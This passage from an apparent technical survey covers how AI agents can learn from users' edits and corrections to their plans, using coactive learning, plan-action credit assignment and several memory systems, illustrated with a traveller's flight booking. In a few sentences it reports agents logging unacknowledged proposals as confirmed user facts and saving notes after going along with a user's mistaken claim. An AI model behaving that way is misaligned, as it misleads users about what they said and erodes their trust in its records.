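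Even a thorough edit can be a bad target if it draws on information that the model didn't have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 clinical notes that an AI product had drafted from consultations and clinicians had then edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. For instance, a clinician might add a recent test result, and a model trained to reproduce such notes would learn to make up test results.

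Because no such data is public, Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic set from 5,821 hospital admissions. Small models drafted discharge summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Fine-tuning on these edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the patients' records. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

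Jeong and colleagues then used a language model to split each edit into separate changes and undo those that the records didn't support. Training on the remaining changes kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the loss of accuracy. In a small check by nurse practitioners, the untrained model's summaries were better supported than those of the model trained on raw edits in eight of ten admissions. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the untrained one in nine. The filter's judgements about whether the records supported a change matched clinicians' in only 78% of the cases checked for one of the models.

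The traveller's edit has the same problem. Her request doesn't mention Monday, so fine-tuning on her plan would make the agent more likely to choose Monday morning flights for people without her deadline. Copying a better-informed teacher failed in the same way in ADAPT. The agent should learn from her edit to ask about the deadline. None of the three objectives trains it to do that, though Reflection-DPO comes closer.

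### Learning from small improvements

Researchers worked out how to learn from partial corrections well before anyone trained language models on them. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) describes a system that proposes something, receives a somewhat better version from the user and updates itself, which the paper calls coactive learning. In one example, a service recommends a film, and the user browses the collection and rents another. Her choice is probably better than the recommendation, but she might have liked a third film even more.

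Their measure of success is average regret, the gap between the best possible proposals and the ones the system made:

$$\mathrm{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\bigr)$$

$U$ is the value to the user, $y^*_t$ is the best possible proposal in round $t$, and $y_t$ is the proposal the system made. The system receives only the user's preference between two versions, never the values of $U$.

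How fast the system learns depends on how much of the gap each edit closes. If the agent's plan is worth 0.6, the traveller's version 0.7 and the best plan 1.0, her edit closes a quarter of the gap. Shivaswamy and Joachims call the share $\alpha$ (unrelated to the bandit's $\alpha$) and add a slack term $\xi_t$ for edits that fall short of it:

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \ge \alpha\,\bigl(U(x_t,y^*_t) - U(x_t,y_t)\bigr) - \xi_t$$

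where $\bar y_t$ is the user's version.

Their basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes each proposal by a list of features $\phi$ and gives each feature a weight. It proposes the option with the highest weighted total and, after an edit, updates the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \phi(x_t,\bar y_t) - \phi(x_t,y_t)$$

For example, an agent might describe each flight by two features, whether it is overnight and how many hundreds of dollars it costs above the cheapest fare. Both weights start at zero. The agent proposes the overnight flight, with features (1, 0), and the traveller replaces it with a morning flight that costs $90 more, with features (0, 0.9). The new weights are (−1, +0.9). The agent has correctly learned that she dislikes overnight flights, but it has also wrongly learned that she likes paying more.

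On her next trip, the agent therefore proposes a daytime flight that costs $200 more than another daytime flight. She picks the cheaper one, and the weights become (−1, −1.1). The agent now treats higher fares as a drawback and will pay up to about $91 to avoid an overnight flight. Her earlier edit was ambiguous, and the agent resolved the ambiguity only after making a mistake on the next trip.

Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that the average regret satisfies

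$$\mathrm{REG}_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w_*$ holds the user's true weights and $R$ limits the size of the feature lists. The proof compares two rates of growth. The agent always proposes the option that it scores highest, so an edit can add only a limited amount to the length of $w$, which after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Every real improvement, though, moves $w$ towards the user's true weights by the amount of that improvement. If users kept finding large improvements, $w$ would have to become longer than the first limit allows. The improvements on offer must therefore shrink on average, and so must the gap to the best plan.

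The system needs four times as many rounds to halve the second term. If edits close a quarter of the gap instead of all of it, the system needs sixteen times as many rounds to reach the same bound. No algorithm can improve on the $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate in general. If developers retrain on edits in batches, so that the system updates only after every $k$ rounds, this term grows by a further factor of $\sqrt{k}$.

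The first term doesn't shrink if users keep making bad edits. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.25 and every tenth edit lowers a plan's value from 0.9 to 0.7, when the best plan is worth 1.0. Each of these edits adds 0.225 of slack, and the bound never falls below 0.09. An unedited plan that could have been better adds slack too. Both problems occurred in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where participants damaged correct plans and trusted flawed ones.

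The guarantee also assumes that a weighted sum of the agent's features captures everything the user values, so an agent with no feature for the airline can't learn that the user prefers a particular airline. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) applies coactive learning to product-like configurations and lets the user criticise a proposal as well as improve it.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the main assumption on search records from 16 students. They moved the results each student had clicked to the top of the original list and had human assessors judge the results' relevance. The new list was better for about 60% of queries, worse for about 10%, and identical for most of the rest. The pattern held even for students who had unknowingly received results in a deliberately worse order. Clicks take less thought than plan edits, but this evidence does at least come from people.

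### Coactive learning with language models

In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) extend the method to language models and prove a more general regret bound, which depends on how well the system learns to rank pairs of responses. Their algorithm, CoRLL, samples one or more responses, shows the user the one the current policy rates highest, and runs DPO on batches of edits as they arrive.

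A model already trained for each task simulated the user. In one version, it supplied a response only slightly better than the draft. In another, it rewrote the last few tokens. Training on rewrites of the last five tokens was enough to improve a 7-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts, as scored by the same simulated user.

Tucker and colleagues compared coactive learning, which trains on the slightly better responses, with training on ordinary preference data, where the model in training writes both responses and the simulated user only picks the better one. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 67% of the time after coactive learning and 56% after ordinary preference training. On helpful replies, the figures were 59% and 54%. Coactive learning had an advantage because half of its training text came from a better model. Tucker and colleagues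 regard that advantage as the point of the method, since real users improve drafts for their own purposes anyway.

The simulated user could also return a worse version when it couldn't find a better one. This happened more often as the drafts improved, eventually in more than 35% of cases for summaries and 45% for helpful replies, but the models still improved. Real users could well make plans worse more often as the plans improve, because there are more ways to worsen a good plan than to improve it.

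DPO worked in all these tests but failed in one of Misra and colleagues' settings, possibly because Tucker and colleagues kept collecting edits to the current model's drafts, while Misra and colleagues trained on a fixed set of edits to the original model's drafts. A developer working from old logs would also be training on a fixed set.

### When the edited object is a plan

An edited email is finished when the user stops editing, but an edited plan still has to work when the agent carries it out. The developer can immediately record that the traveller preferred her version, but can't tell until later whether it got her to London on time. The agent may also have failed to follow it.

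The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. A user may save the trip by changing just one word, from "Monday night" to "Monday morning", or may rename all four steps without changing what the plan does. An agent could therefore reduce how much users edit its plans without planning any better.

A developer could instead judge the plan by its outcome, but the outcome also depends on how well the agent executes the plan. Suppose the edited plan is right 90% of the time and the original 50%, and a wrong plan always fails. If the agent always executes a right plan correctly, comparing one run of each will favour the original in 10% of the cases where the results differ. If the agent executes right plans correctly only 60% of the time, the success rates fall to 54% and 30%, and the share favouring the original rises to about 27%.

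Recording a preference when the user makes the edit avoids this noise but labels harmful edits as improvements. The developer needs to know which part of the run went wrong.

### Dividing credit between plan and action

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tackle this problem in agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen. The plan here is just the next action, which the agent describes in its reasoning before it issues the command. In one example, the agent correctly plans to tap a plus button but then issues a command to launch an app.

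GRPO gives the whole response a single advantage, so when an incorrect command follows a correct plan, training on the failure makes both less likely. Rewarding agreement between the plan and the command doesn't solve this, because the agent could learn to change its plan to fit a wrong command.

PACT compares both parts with a reference action, which is the correct next action according to the training data. It steps in only when the plan matches the reference, the action doesn't, and the action also contradicts the plan. It then makes two changes:

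- It protects the plan. For the tokens that express the plan, it replaces the advantage $A$ with $\max(A, 0)$. If the response has an advantage of −1, the plan's tokens get 0 and all the other tokens still get −1.
- It repairs the action. It keeps the agent's reasoning, swaps in the reference action and trains the model to prefer that action to its own, using a method similar to DPO.

If the plan is wrong, PACT does not change the ordinary reward, because there is no point in teaching an agent to follow a bad plan or in changing a correct action to match one.

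Cai and colleagues trained four versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from phones, then adapted the four methods to desktop computers. These are the success rates on AndroidWorld, which has 116 phone tasks, and OSWorld, which has 369 desktop tasks:

| Training | AndroidWorld | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.3% | 40.9% |
| With repair of any wrong action | 61.2% | 41.2% |
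| With repair only where the plan was right | 62.9% | 42.6% |
| With repair and plan protection (PACT) | 69.0% | 44.2% |

Most of the gain on phones came from protecting the plan. With that step, the agent completed seven more tasks on AndroidWorld and six more on OSWorld, so few that chance may explain part of the gain.

Two smaller tests separate planning from execution. In the first, Cai and colleagues took 23 situations in which the GRPO model had stated a valid plan but launched an app instead of following it. They gave each model the same plan and had it choose only the action. The GRPO model chose correctly in 13 cases. PACT and the version with repair but no protection both chose correctly in all 23, so protection made no difference once the plan was fixed.

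In the second test, the models wrote their own plans in 30 situations prone to this kind of error. PACT wrote 23 correct plans, compared with 19 for the version without protection. It followed a correct plan with a correct, matching action in 19 situations, compared with 13 for the other version. The samples are small, but the results support the explanation that repair improves execution while protection preserves good planning.

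PACT's reference actions come from annotated training data, not from users. A plan that a user has accepted could perhaps replace part of the reference. If the traveller has approved a Monday morning flight and the agent books an overnight one, the developer has some reason to protect the plan and correct the booking. But acceptance is much weaker evidence than an annotated action, since people often trust flawed plans. PACT also needs plans specific enough to check by rule, such as a tap at a given point on the screen, and a step such as "find a suitable hotel" matches many actions.

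### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have trained an agent on users' edits to its plans and then tested it on new tasks. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes several systems that let users revise plans, including AIPOM for agents' plans in general, Dango for data processing and PlanFitting for exercise. In these systems, revisions shape the current plan. The survey's evidence that learning from past edits reduces later editing comes from Gao and colleagues' work on writing.

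Other researchers have trained agents on machine-generated plan revisions. *DiffuPlan* (2026) trains a model to rewrite its own plan in place when a search finds new evidence. This teaches the agent to respond to evidence, but the revisions contain no information about what a user wants.

*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) is closer to training on users' changes, because the edits come from outside the agent. A second model changes the agent's working state during a task to steer it away from unproductive steps. The researchers then fine-tune the agent on verified, high-quality runs, including the second model's revisions, so that it can learn to avoid the same mistakes without help. The same procedure could use a traveller's edits. But it selects whole runs by quality, without separating planning from execution, so a good revision followed by a failed booking would probably be excluded from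 the training data along with the bad revisions.

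## Storing answers and edited plans for later tasks

An agent that learns by storing text instead of changing its model has to decide what to keep, write it in a reusable form, retrieve it when it is relevant to a task, and revise or delete it when it is no longer true. After the flight swap, for instance, the agent would need to find its note about overnight flights when the traveller asks for the Berlin trip, and change the note if she comes to like sleeping on planes. A mistake at any of these steps can mean she has to make the same correction again.

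### Turning an edit into a written preference

CIPHER, the method in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, is an early worked example. For each new document, it does the following:

1. It converts the document into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts, and finds the past documents with the closest vectors.
2. Each past document has a short description of what the user seemed to want. A language model combines these descriptions into one.
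3. The agent writes a draft with the combined description in its prompt, and the user edits the draft.
4. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, a language model compares the two versions and describes the preference that best explains the change. Otherwise, the agent keeps the description it used for the draft.
5. The agent stores the description with the document's vector.

Without the threshold, the model would have to explain edits that changed almost nothing. It would infer from them that the user has no preferences, even though the draft had already satisfied the user's preferences.

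Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on the two writing tasks that Misra and colleagues later reused, with 200 documents for each. GPT-4 played both the agent and the user, whose preferences depended on the kind of document. News articles, for example, had to be retold for young children. These are the total edit costs, in tokens:

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
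| One preference for everything, inferred from the first edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits, shown in full | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| The same, with the agent inferring a preference before it writes | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, combining five similar cases | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

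Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. The 73% comes from a version that measures similarity differently from the one in the table, which reduced editing for emails by 68%.

Applying one preference to every document made summaries worse than learning nothing, presumably because a style that suits a children's story doesn't suit a set of notes. Short descriptions of preferences also worked better than the full text of past edits and took up far less of the prompt. But CIPHER's output still needed about five times as much editing as that of an agent that knew the true preferences. For summaries, its description was closest to the correct preference only 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

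The evidence from human participants is limited. Seven people recruited through the researchers' personal network compared summaries from CIPHER with summaries based on full past edits, and CIPHER's was preferred in 11 of 15 pairs. Three others edited summaries, but to match preferences the researchers gave them rather than their own.

CIPHER only adds entries, so an old preference stays until a user rewrites it by hand. Later systems have added ways to replace entries, conditions on when they apply, and support for agents that use tools. In *Decision Context*, Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) call CIPHER the closest earlier work on reusing users' revisions. Their system also learns from corrections in conversation and from failed tool calls, and it can bring up a rule between steps of a task.

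### Saved plans in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI saves procedures as plans. When the user asks, a language model reads the full record of a finished run, including her messages, and writes a new plan in the usual format. The saved plan can therefore differ from the one she accepted, for instance by including a correction she made halfway through. The system stores it under a description of the task in a gallery, where she can inspect or edit it, or write a new plan from scratch.

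The system suggests relevant saved plans as the user types a new request. She can also turn on automatic retrieval, which rewrites the new task in general terms, generates topic phrases for it and looks up the stored plans with the most similar topics. A language model then discards irrelevant plans and passes at most one to the Orchestrator as a hint.

A saved plan shows what to do but may leave out why. Suppose the London plan contains the step "pick the cheapest flight that leaves on Monday morning", and the traveller attaches the plan to a request for a Thursday meeting in Berlin. The Orchestrator will probably drop "Monday", but the plan doesn't show whether "morning" was included because of the deadline or because she dislikes overnight flights. She could prevent this by rewriting the step in the gallery.

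The 12-person study did not test memory, so it is unknown how often saved plans keep users' corrections or help with new tasks. Mozannar and colleagues note that users also need memory for preferences and personal information, which saved plans don't cover.

### Conditions that a planner can check

*HierarchiCraft* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) stores feedback in a stricter form. Its agent uses a hierarchical task network, a planner that breaks a goal into smaller and smaller subtasks until it reaches single actions. Each stored method gives one way to break down a task and lists its preconditions, the facts that must be true before the planner can use the method. The planner rules out methods whose preconditions aren't met, ranks the rest by score and proposes the best one.

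Users can give feedback by choosing a different breakdown, editing steps on the screen, or describing a new method in plain language for the system to translate. Successes, failures and approvals change a method's score, and a user can add a precondition to limit when the planner uses the method. A method for the traveller might require an arrival deadline and contain two subtasks: discard flights that land too late, then pick the cheapest one left.

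In Magentic-UI, a language model judges whether a saved plan fits the new task. HierarchiCraft instead uses a program to check preconditions that the user can also read. The drawback is that every condition must be one the program can check. HierarchiCraft checks its conditions against the state of a game, which is much easier for a program to read than most websites. A condition such as "She has an important meeting the next day" would be harder to check.

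Zhou and colleagues claim a comparative evaluation in their abstract, but the paper contains no results from one. Their study of ten people covered three existing agents. In a task to book a hotel for 4–12 July, one agent first chose 9–12 July, then chose 4 July to 12 August after being corrected. Even when the agent got the dates right, participants doubted it would get them right next time.

### Whether users have to repeat themselves

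Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark, DC-Bench, tests this doubt directly. In a typical scenario, the agent receives corrections while working on one company and then gets a task about another company in a new session. If it makes the old mistake, a user would have to repeat the correction. The benchmark has 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support, and Vahdat and Vaezipoor ran each one five times. These are the average scores for following the corrections:

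| What the agent had from earlier sessions | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Mem0, a memory for facts | 12% |
| Zep, a memory for facts | 15% |
| AWM, workflows drawn from past runs | 34% |
| Memp, procedures drawn from past runs | 49% |
| Excerpts from the raw session logs | 55% |
| Vahdat and Vaezipoor's rules | 95% |

Their system turns each series of corrections into a short rule, phrased as a command. It also finds the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake, and brings up the rule when a later task reaches a similar point. It adds formatting rules at the start instead, because searching by similarity rarely finds them. For example, a rule about writing "USD" next to amounts bears little resemblance to a question about a company called Beta.

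Forgetting is only part of the problem, because agents with the whole original conversation still in view complied 69% of the time on 54 of the scenarios. Adding the rules raised this to 90%.

The 95% probably makes the system look better than it is, since the same team built the system, the benchmark and the adapted versions of AWM and Memp. Vahdat and Vaezipoor also acknowledge that Mem0 and Zep might do better with other settings. Agents with Mem0 did much better in *TellOnce*, although that was a different test. The comparison doesn't show whether the wording, timing or placement of the rules mattered most.

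Adding a reason to each rule didn't improve compliance and sometimes slightly lowered it, because the model would use the reason to justify an exception. DC-Bench counts such an exception as a failure, but the traveller might want it if she avoided the overnight flight only because of her deadline.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much weaker results over a longer period. They ran four simulated users through 99 sessions each, covering four months of work and personal life. The agents had to learn 14 preferences about the interaction, such as how to ask for missing information and when to act without approval. Users revealed these preferences only by reacting to what the agent did, and most came up in three sessions. After the last session, each agent had to choose the right setting for every preference, for both work and personal life.

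The table gives averages over four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The middle column covers preferences that differ between work and personal life, and the last covers preferences that changed during the four months. An agent scores in those columns only if it gets both settings right.

| Memory | Right setting | Right at work and in personal life | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
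| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Raw messages, retrieved by similarity | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Text file, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Correct setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choice would get 45.2% of the settings right, so users of any of the three retrieval systems would have to repeat themselves about as often as they would with no memory.

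The main weakness seems to be retrieval. Li and colleagues examined what the agents saw before choosing. An applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 cases with the retrieval systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the text file. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All the systems had stored the objection, but the search through raw messages returned the old reminder but not the objection, and the agent chose to keep sending reminders. An objection to the agent's manner rarely resembles the next task, so a similarity search tends to miss it.

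Some studies report more lasting benefits. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a memory for preferences raised task success and reduced users' effort over several sessions with simulated users, and improved people's experience in a user study.

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) measures how long repairs lasted when agents wrote their own lessons from mistakes. Of the mistakes an agent had repaired once, 76.9% stayed repaired the second time it met the task, and 67.3% through the third. For an agent that retried without storing a lesson, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. Much of the apparent memory therefore came from agents happening to get the task right again. The lessons didn't come from users, and the test only repeated old tasks.

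### Entries that should not have been stored

An agent can also record something the user never said. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines what two personal agents wrote to memory after making proposals the user didn't acknowledge. The agents recorded 86–100% of the proposals they stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. For example, if an agent suggests a hotel near the station and the traveller doesn't respond, it might record that she wants to stay near stations.

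Even a genuine correction may not belong in memory. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that looks for corrections in a user's replies but does not keep those that matter only for the current task. It stores corrections for a particular situation together with the conditions under which they apply. Such a system should leave out the traveller's Monday deadline but store a rule about flights, noting that it applies before important meetings.

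### Stale preferences

Clarifying questions do little to catch outdated entries, because an agent that finds a clear note in memory has no reason to ask. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) therefore have the agent ask questions before it acts and take corrections afterwards, and store what it learns from both in a separate memory for each user. In their example, an agent asks Kate for her favourite drink, and she says Coke. It later serves her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea then. When her taste changes to coffee, the agent serves tea without asking and needs another correction.

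They prove that the expected number of mistakes over $T$ tasks is at most on the order of

$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

where $K$ is how often the user's preferences change, $\gamma$ is the share of tasks in which the agent is unsure, and $k$ is the number of questions it asks in each of those, with $m$ equally informative answers to each question. Suppose the traveller takes 100 trips, changes her mind three times, and leaves the agent unsure on 40 trips. Ignoring constant factors, one question with four answers leaves 10 mistakes on the uncertain trips, and two questions leave 2.5. Extra questions don't remove the three mistakes from her changes of mind, because the agent makes those when it feels sure.

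The proof assumes that the agent asks only when it is unsure. An agent that occasionally checked an old note with the user could catch some changes earlier, but it would ask a few needless questions. The proof also assumes that one correction fixes the memory and that the agent then uses it, which Li and colleagues' results make doubtful. In simulated household and shopping tasks, Liang and colleagues found that using both kinds of feedback consistently beat using one kind or having no memory.

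An old entry can also influence an agent that has found the new one. In an example from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a user asks for resources on Indian classical music, and the agent recommends suitable ones but connects them to the user's former interest in texts and rhythms from the Pacific Islands.

### The right entry in the wrong place

In Li and colleagues' study, the text file helped agents keep up with changes but made them worse at separating work from personal life. When a user's work and personal settings differed, the agent applied one context's setting to both in 26.9% of cases. One simulated user had asked, in a personal session, to handle one task at a time. The memory recorded this as a general rule, and agents built on three of the four models then applied it at work, where the user wanted related topics organised together.

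Adding memory can break behaviour that was already correct. In a DC-Bench scenario built to test this, the agent passed every run without memory. Three of Vahdat and Vaezipoor's four earlier memory designs lowered its score to zero, and the fourth lowered it to 40%.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a selector that can choose one stored correction or none. Suppose an agent searches a database for people aged at least 18 but writes the condition as "over 18". The memory can store the fix along with the requirement that 18 be included. If a later, almost identical request asks for people strictly above 18, the selector should leave that correction out. The corrections come from an automatic check of the results, which provides much clearer feedback than most users do.

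### Conflicting entries and other people's preferences

When several people share an agent, their corrections can conflict. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system keeps every version with the name of the person who gave it. If the current user gave one of the conflicting corrections, the system follows that user's rule. Otherwise it follows the rule supported by the most corrections, or neither if there is a tie. A later correction replaces an earlier one only if it comes from the same person. Choosing the rule with the most corrections makes sense for a company's reporting format but less so for personal flight preferences.

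Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents this kind of mixing, but it doesn't help when one user makes a request on behalf of others. *MemSyco-Bench* describes agents applying a user's memories to other people or to shared decisions. If the traveller books a trip for her whole team, her colleagues may not share her dislike of overnight flights.

### Taking a correction back

Telling an agent that it has learned something wrong may not remove the error from its saved notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents that have saved notes after going along with a user's mistaken claim. Without correction, one agent failed 36.3% of later tasks in the same subject area. When the user withdrew the claim in conversation, the rate fell only to 33.6%. Corrections aimed at the notes lowered it to 30.3%, roughly the rate when the claim affected only one session. A strong instruction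 given when the agent wrote the notes worked about as well as two turns of editing them afterwards.

Deleting the entry may not be enough either. *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that a correction also has to reach any pending decision that relied on the old information. If the traveller removes a preference for aisle seats while the agent is halfway through a booking, the plan may still include an aisle seat. Summaries that drop an entry's source or date cause a related problem, because the agent can no longer tell which statement a correction was meant to replace.

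### Memory compared with training

| | Stored memory | Training on interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can affect the next task | Takes effect after the developer collects records and retrains |
| Reversibility | Delete the entry and anything derived from it | Return to an earlier model, which also loses whatever else it learned since |
| Inspection | The user can read the entry | The developer has to test the model's behaviour |
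| Reach | Usually one user | Everyone who uses the model, unless each has a separate version |

CIPHER can use an edit on the next document, while Misra and colleagues trained on thousands of edited texts. Gao and colleagues also argue that retraining a model for each of millions of users would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before its release. Memory also adds work to every task, because the agent has to search it and read the results.

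A readable entry doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Li and colleagues identified five settings that agents found especially hard to carry out, such as hiding their reasoning or keeping replies terse. When agents were given the correct setting, they chose it 96% of the time, up from 33%, but the share of replies that followed it well rose only from 24% to 59%. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then added a section giving three reasons for picking a particular day. Training may work better than stored entries for habits like these.

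Developers can also train an agent to use its memory better for all users, while keeping each person's preferences in that person's own notes rather than in the weights. *COUNTERMEM* trains only the selector and leaves the language model unchanged. Mehri and colleagues use the behaviour of simulated users to train agents to reflect more thoroughly on a session and update their memory more effectively.

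## Inferring the goal or rule behind a correction

Suppose the traveller deletes an overnight flight from a plan without giving a reason. She may have a standing rule against overnight flights. She may want to avoid one on this trip only, perhaps because she has a meeting the next morning. Or she may have objected to something else about the flight, such as the airline or a long layover. What the agent should propose for her next trip depends on which of these is true.

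### What one deletion reveals

The agent can compare the explanations with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each one by the chance that she would have deleted the flight if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These numbers are illustrative:

| Explanation | Before any edit | Chance of the first deletion | After the first deletion | Chance of a deletion on another trip | After both deletions |
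|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| This trip only | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Something else about the flight | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

After the first deletion, the three products are 0.18, 0.45 and 0.09, which add up to 0.72. The probability of a standing rule is 0.18/0.72, or 0.25. The deletion makes "something else" less likely, but the odds of a standing rule against a one-off wish are still 2 to 5, because both explanations predict the deletion equally well.

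A second deletion on another trip helps, because it would be surprising if she had wanted to avoid an overnight flight only on the first trip. It raises the probability of a standing rule to about 0.69. If she had instead left an overnight flight in the second plan, which has chances of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.7 under the three explanations, the probability would have fallen to about 0.04, assuming she read the plan.

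The agent may never get this second piece of evidence. If it proposes only morning flights after the first deletion, she has no overnight flight to delete or accept. If it keeps proposing overnight flights, it will learn more, but she may have to make the same correction again.

### A question that completes the edit

The agent could instead use the edit to choose a question, such as "Should I avoid overnight flights on future trips too?" Suppose she answers correctly 95% of the time, whichever explanation is true. A "yes" raises the probability of a standing rule from 0.25 to about 0.86, and a "no" lowers it to about 0.02. The agent learns more from either answer than it would from a second deletion, and it does so before planning another trip. Whether to ask still depends on how useful the answer would be for her later trips.

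Agents rarely ask about standing rules on their own. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) created 20 simulated users with a total of 284 hidden rules. Agents could ask questions while helping each user with everyday tasks, then worked alone on tasks that each depended on one of the rules. Supplying the relevant rule raised the success rates of eight models by 62 to 77 percentage points. Prompting the models to ask about reusable rules recovered at most 15.5% of that gain.

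The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because Wu and colleagues kept only rules that an uninformed agent would tend to break. The simulated users also never volunteered their rules, so the agents had few clues about which questions would be useful. A deleted flight is a much stronger clue, so asking a good follow-up question should be easier than the benchmark's task, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

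### A correction as evidence about a hidden reward

The same reasoning works when there are too many possible explanations to list. Robots traditionally treated a push from a person as a disturbance and returned to their planned path once the person let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) argues that a push is information about how the robot should do its task. In the paper's example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table, and a person pushes its arm down. The robot should then keep the mug low for the rest of the journey.

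They assume that the person wants the robot to maximise a reward whose weights the robot doesn't know:

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x,u_R,u_H) - \lambda \lVert u_H \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the robot's position and velocity, $u_R$ is its own action and $u_H$ is the force the person applies. The features $\phi$ describe things such as the height of the mug, and $\theta$ says how much each feature matters. The last term is a penalty for the person's effort. After a push, the robot updates its belief $b$ about the weights:

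$$b'(\theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\,u_R+u_H;\,\theta)}\, b(\theta)$$

$Q$ is the total reward that would follow from the combined action if the robot behaved ideally afterwards. The flight example is a simplified version of this calculation, with three explanations instead of every possible set of weights.

A robot arm can't do this calculation exactly in real time, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify it. The robot extends the push into a whole path that the person seems to want, and it keeps only the most probable weights. It then treats that path as an edited version of the planned one and updates the weights as Shivaswamy and Joachims' preference perceptron does, apart from a factor that sets the size of each step.

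An agent that keeps only the most probable explanation loses information. After the first deletion, it would conclude that the traveller's objection applied to one trip. It would drop the 0.25 chance of a standing rule, so it would have no reason to ask a question. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot never tries to gather information, though they expect that robots doing more complex tasks will probably need to.

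They tested the method with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. Each person had to get a robot arm to keep a cup upright, carry it closer to a table and steer it away from a laptop. Participants used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing the arm that learned from pushes than one that returned to its original path, and the learning arm came closer to the desired behaviour. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but didn't find it more predictable. The researchers had chosen the desired behaviour and shown it to participants in advance, so the robot was not inferring participants' own preferences. The study measured improvement within a task and did not establish when a robot should apply what it has learned to a new one.

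A correction can also change things the person meant to leave alone. Someone who pushes the arm down may accidentally tilt the cup. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a version that assumes each correction is meant to change one feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that the correction most probably targeted, which in practice is roughly the one that changed most.

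In the earlier perceptron example, this version could stop the agent from concluding that the traveller likes paying more. The overnight feature fell by 1 and the fare, in hundreds of dollars, rose by 0.9, so the agent would change only the weight for overnight flights. This result depends on the units, though. With fares in tens of dollars, the fare would have risen by 9, and the agent would have concluded only that the traveller likes paying more. Losey and colleagues scale every feature to between 0 and 1, but a developer still has to choose how large a change in fare counts as 1.

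### Prohibitions that explain what someone avoids

A rule such as "never book an overnight flight" doesn't fit naturally into a weighted sum. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the reward as known and look for prohibitions that explain why someone avoided otherwise good actions. They assume that the probability of a course of action $\xi$ under a set of constraints $C$ is

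$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{Z(C)}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ is 1 if $\xi$ obeys every constraint and 0 otherwise, and $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a prohibition removes some options and makes the remaining ones more probable. The best explanation is the prohibition that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the person did.

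Suppose the agent expects, from fares and times alone, that the traveller would choose an overnight flight for 40% of her trips and a stop in Paris for 5%. She then books five trips with neither. A ban on overnight flights makes those bookings $1/0.6^5$, or about 13, times as probable as they would be with no ban. A ban on stops in Paris makes them only about 1.3 times as probable, because the agent expected few such stops anyway. Similarly, in a test on a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's method missed a real ban on one diagonal move because the move led away from the goal and would have been rare even without the ban.

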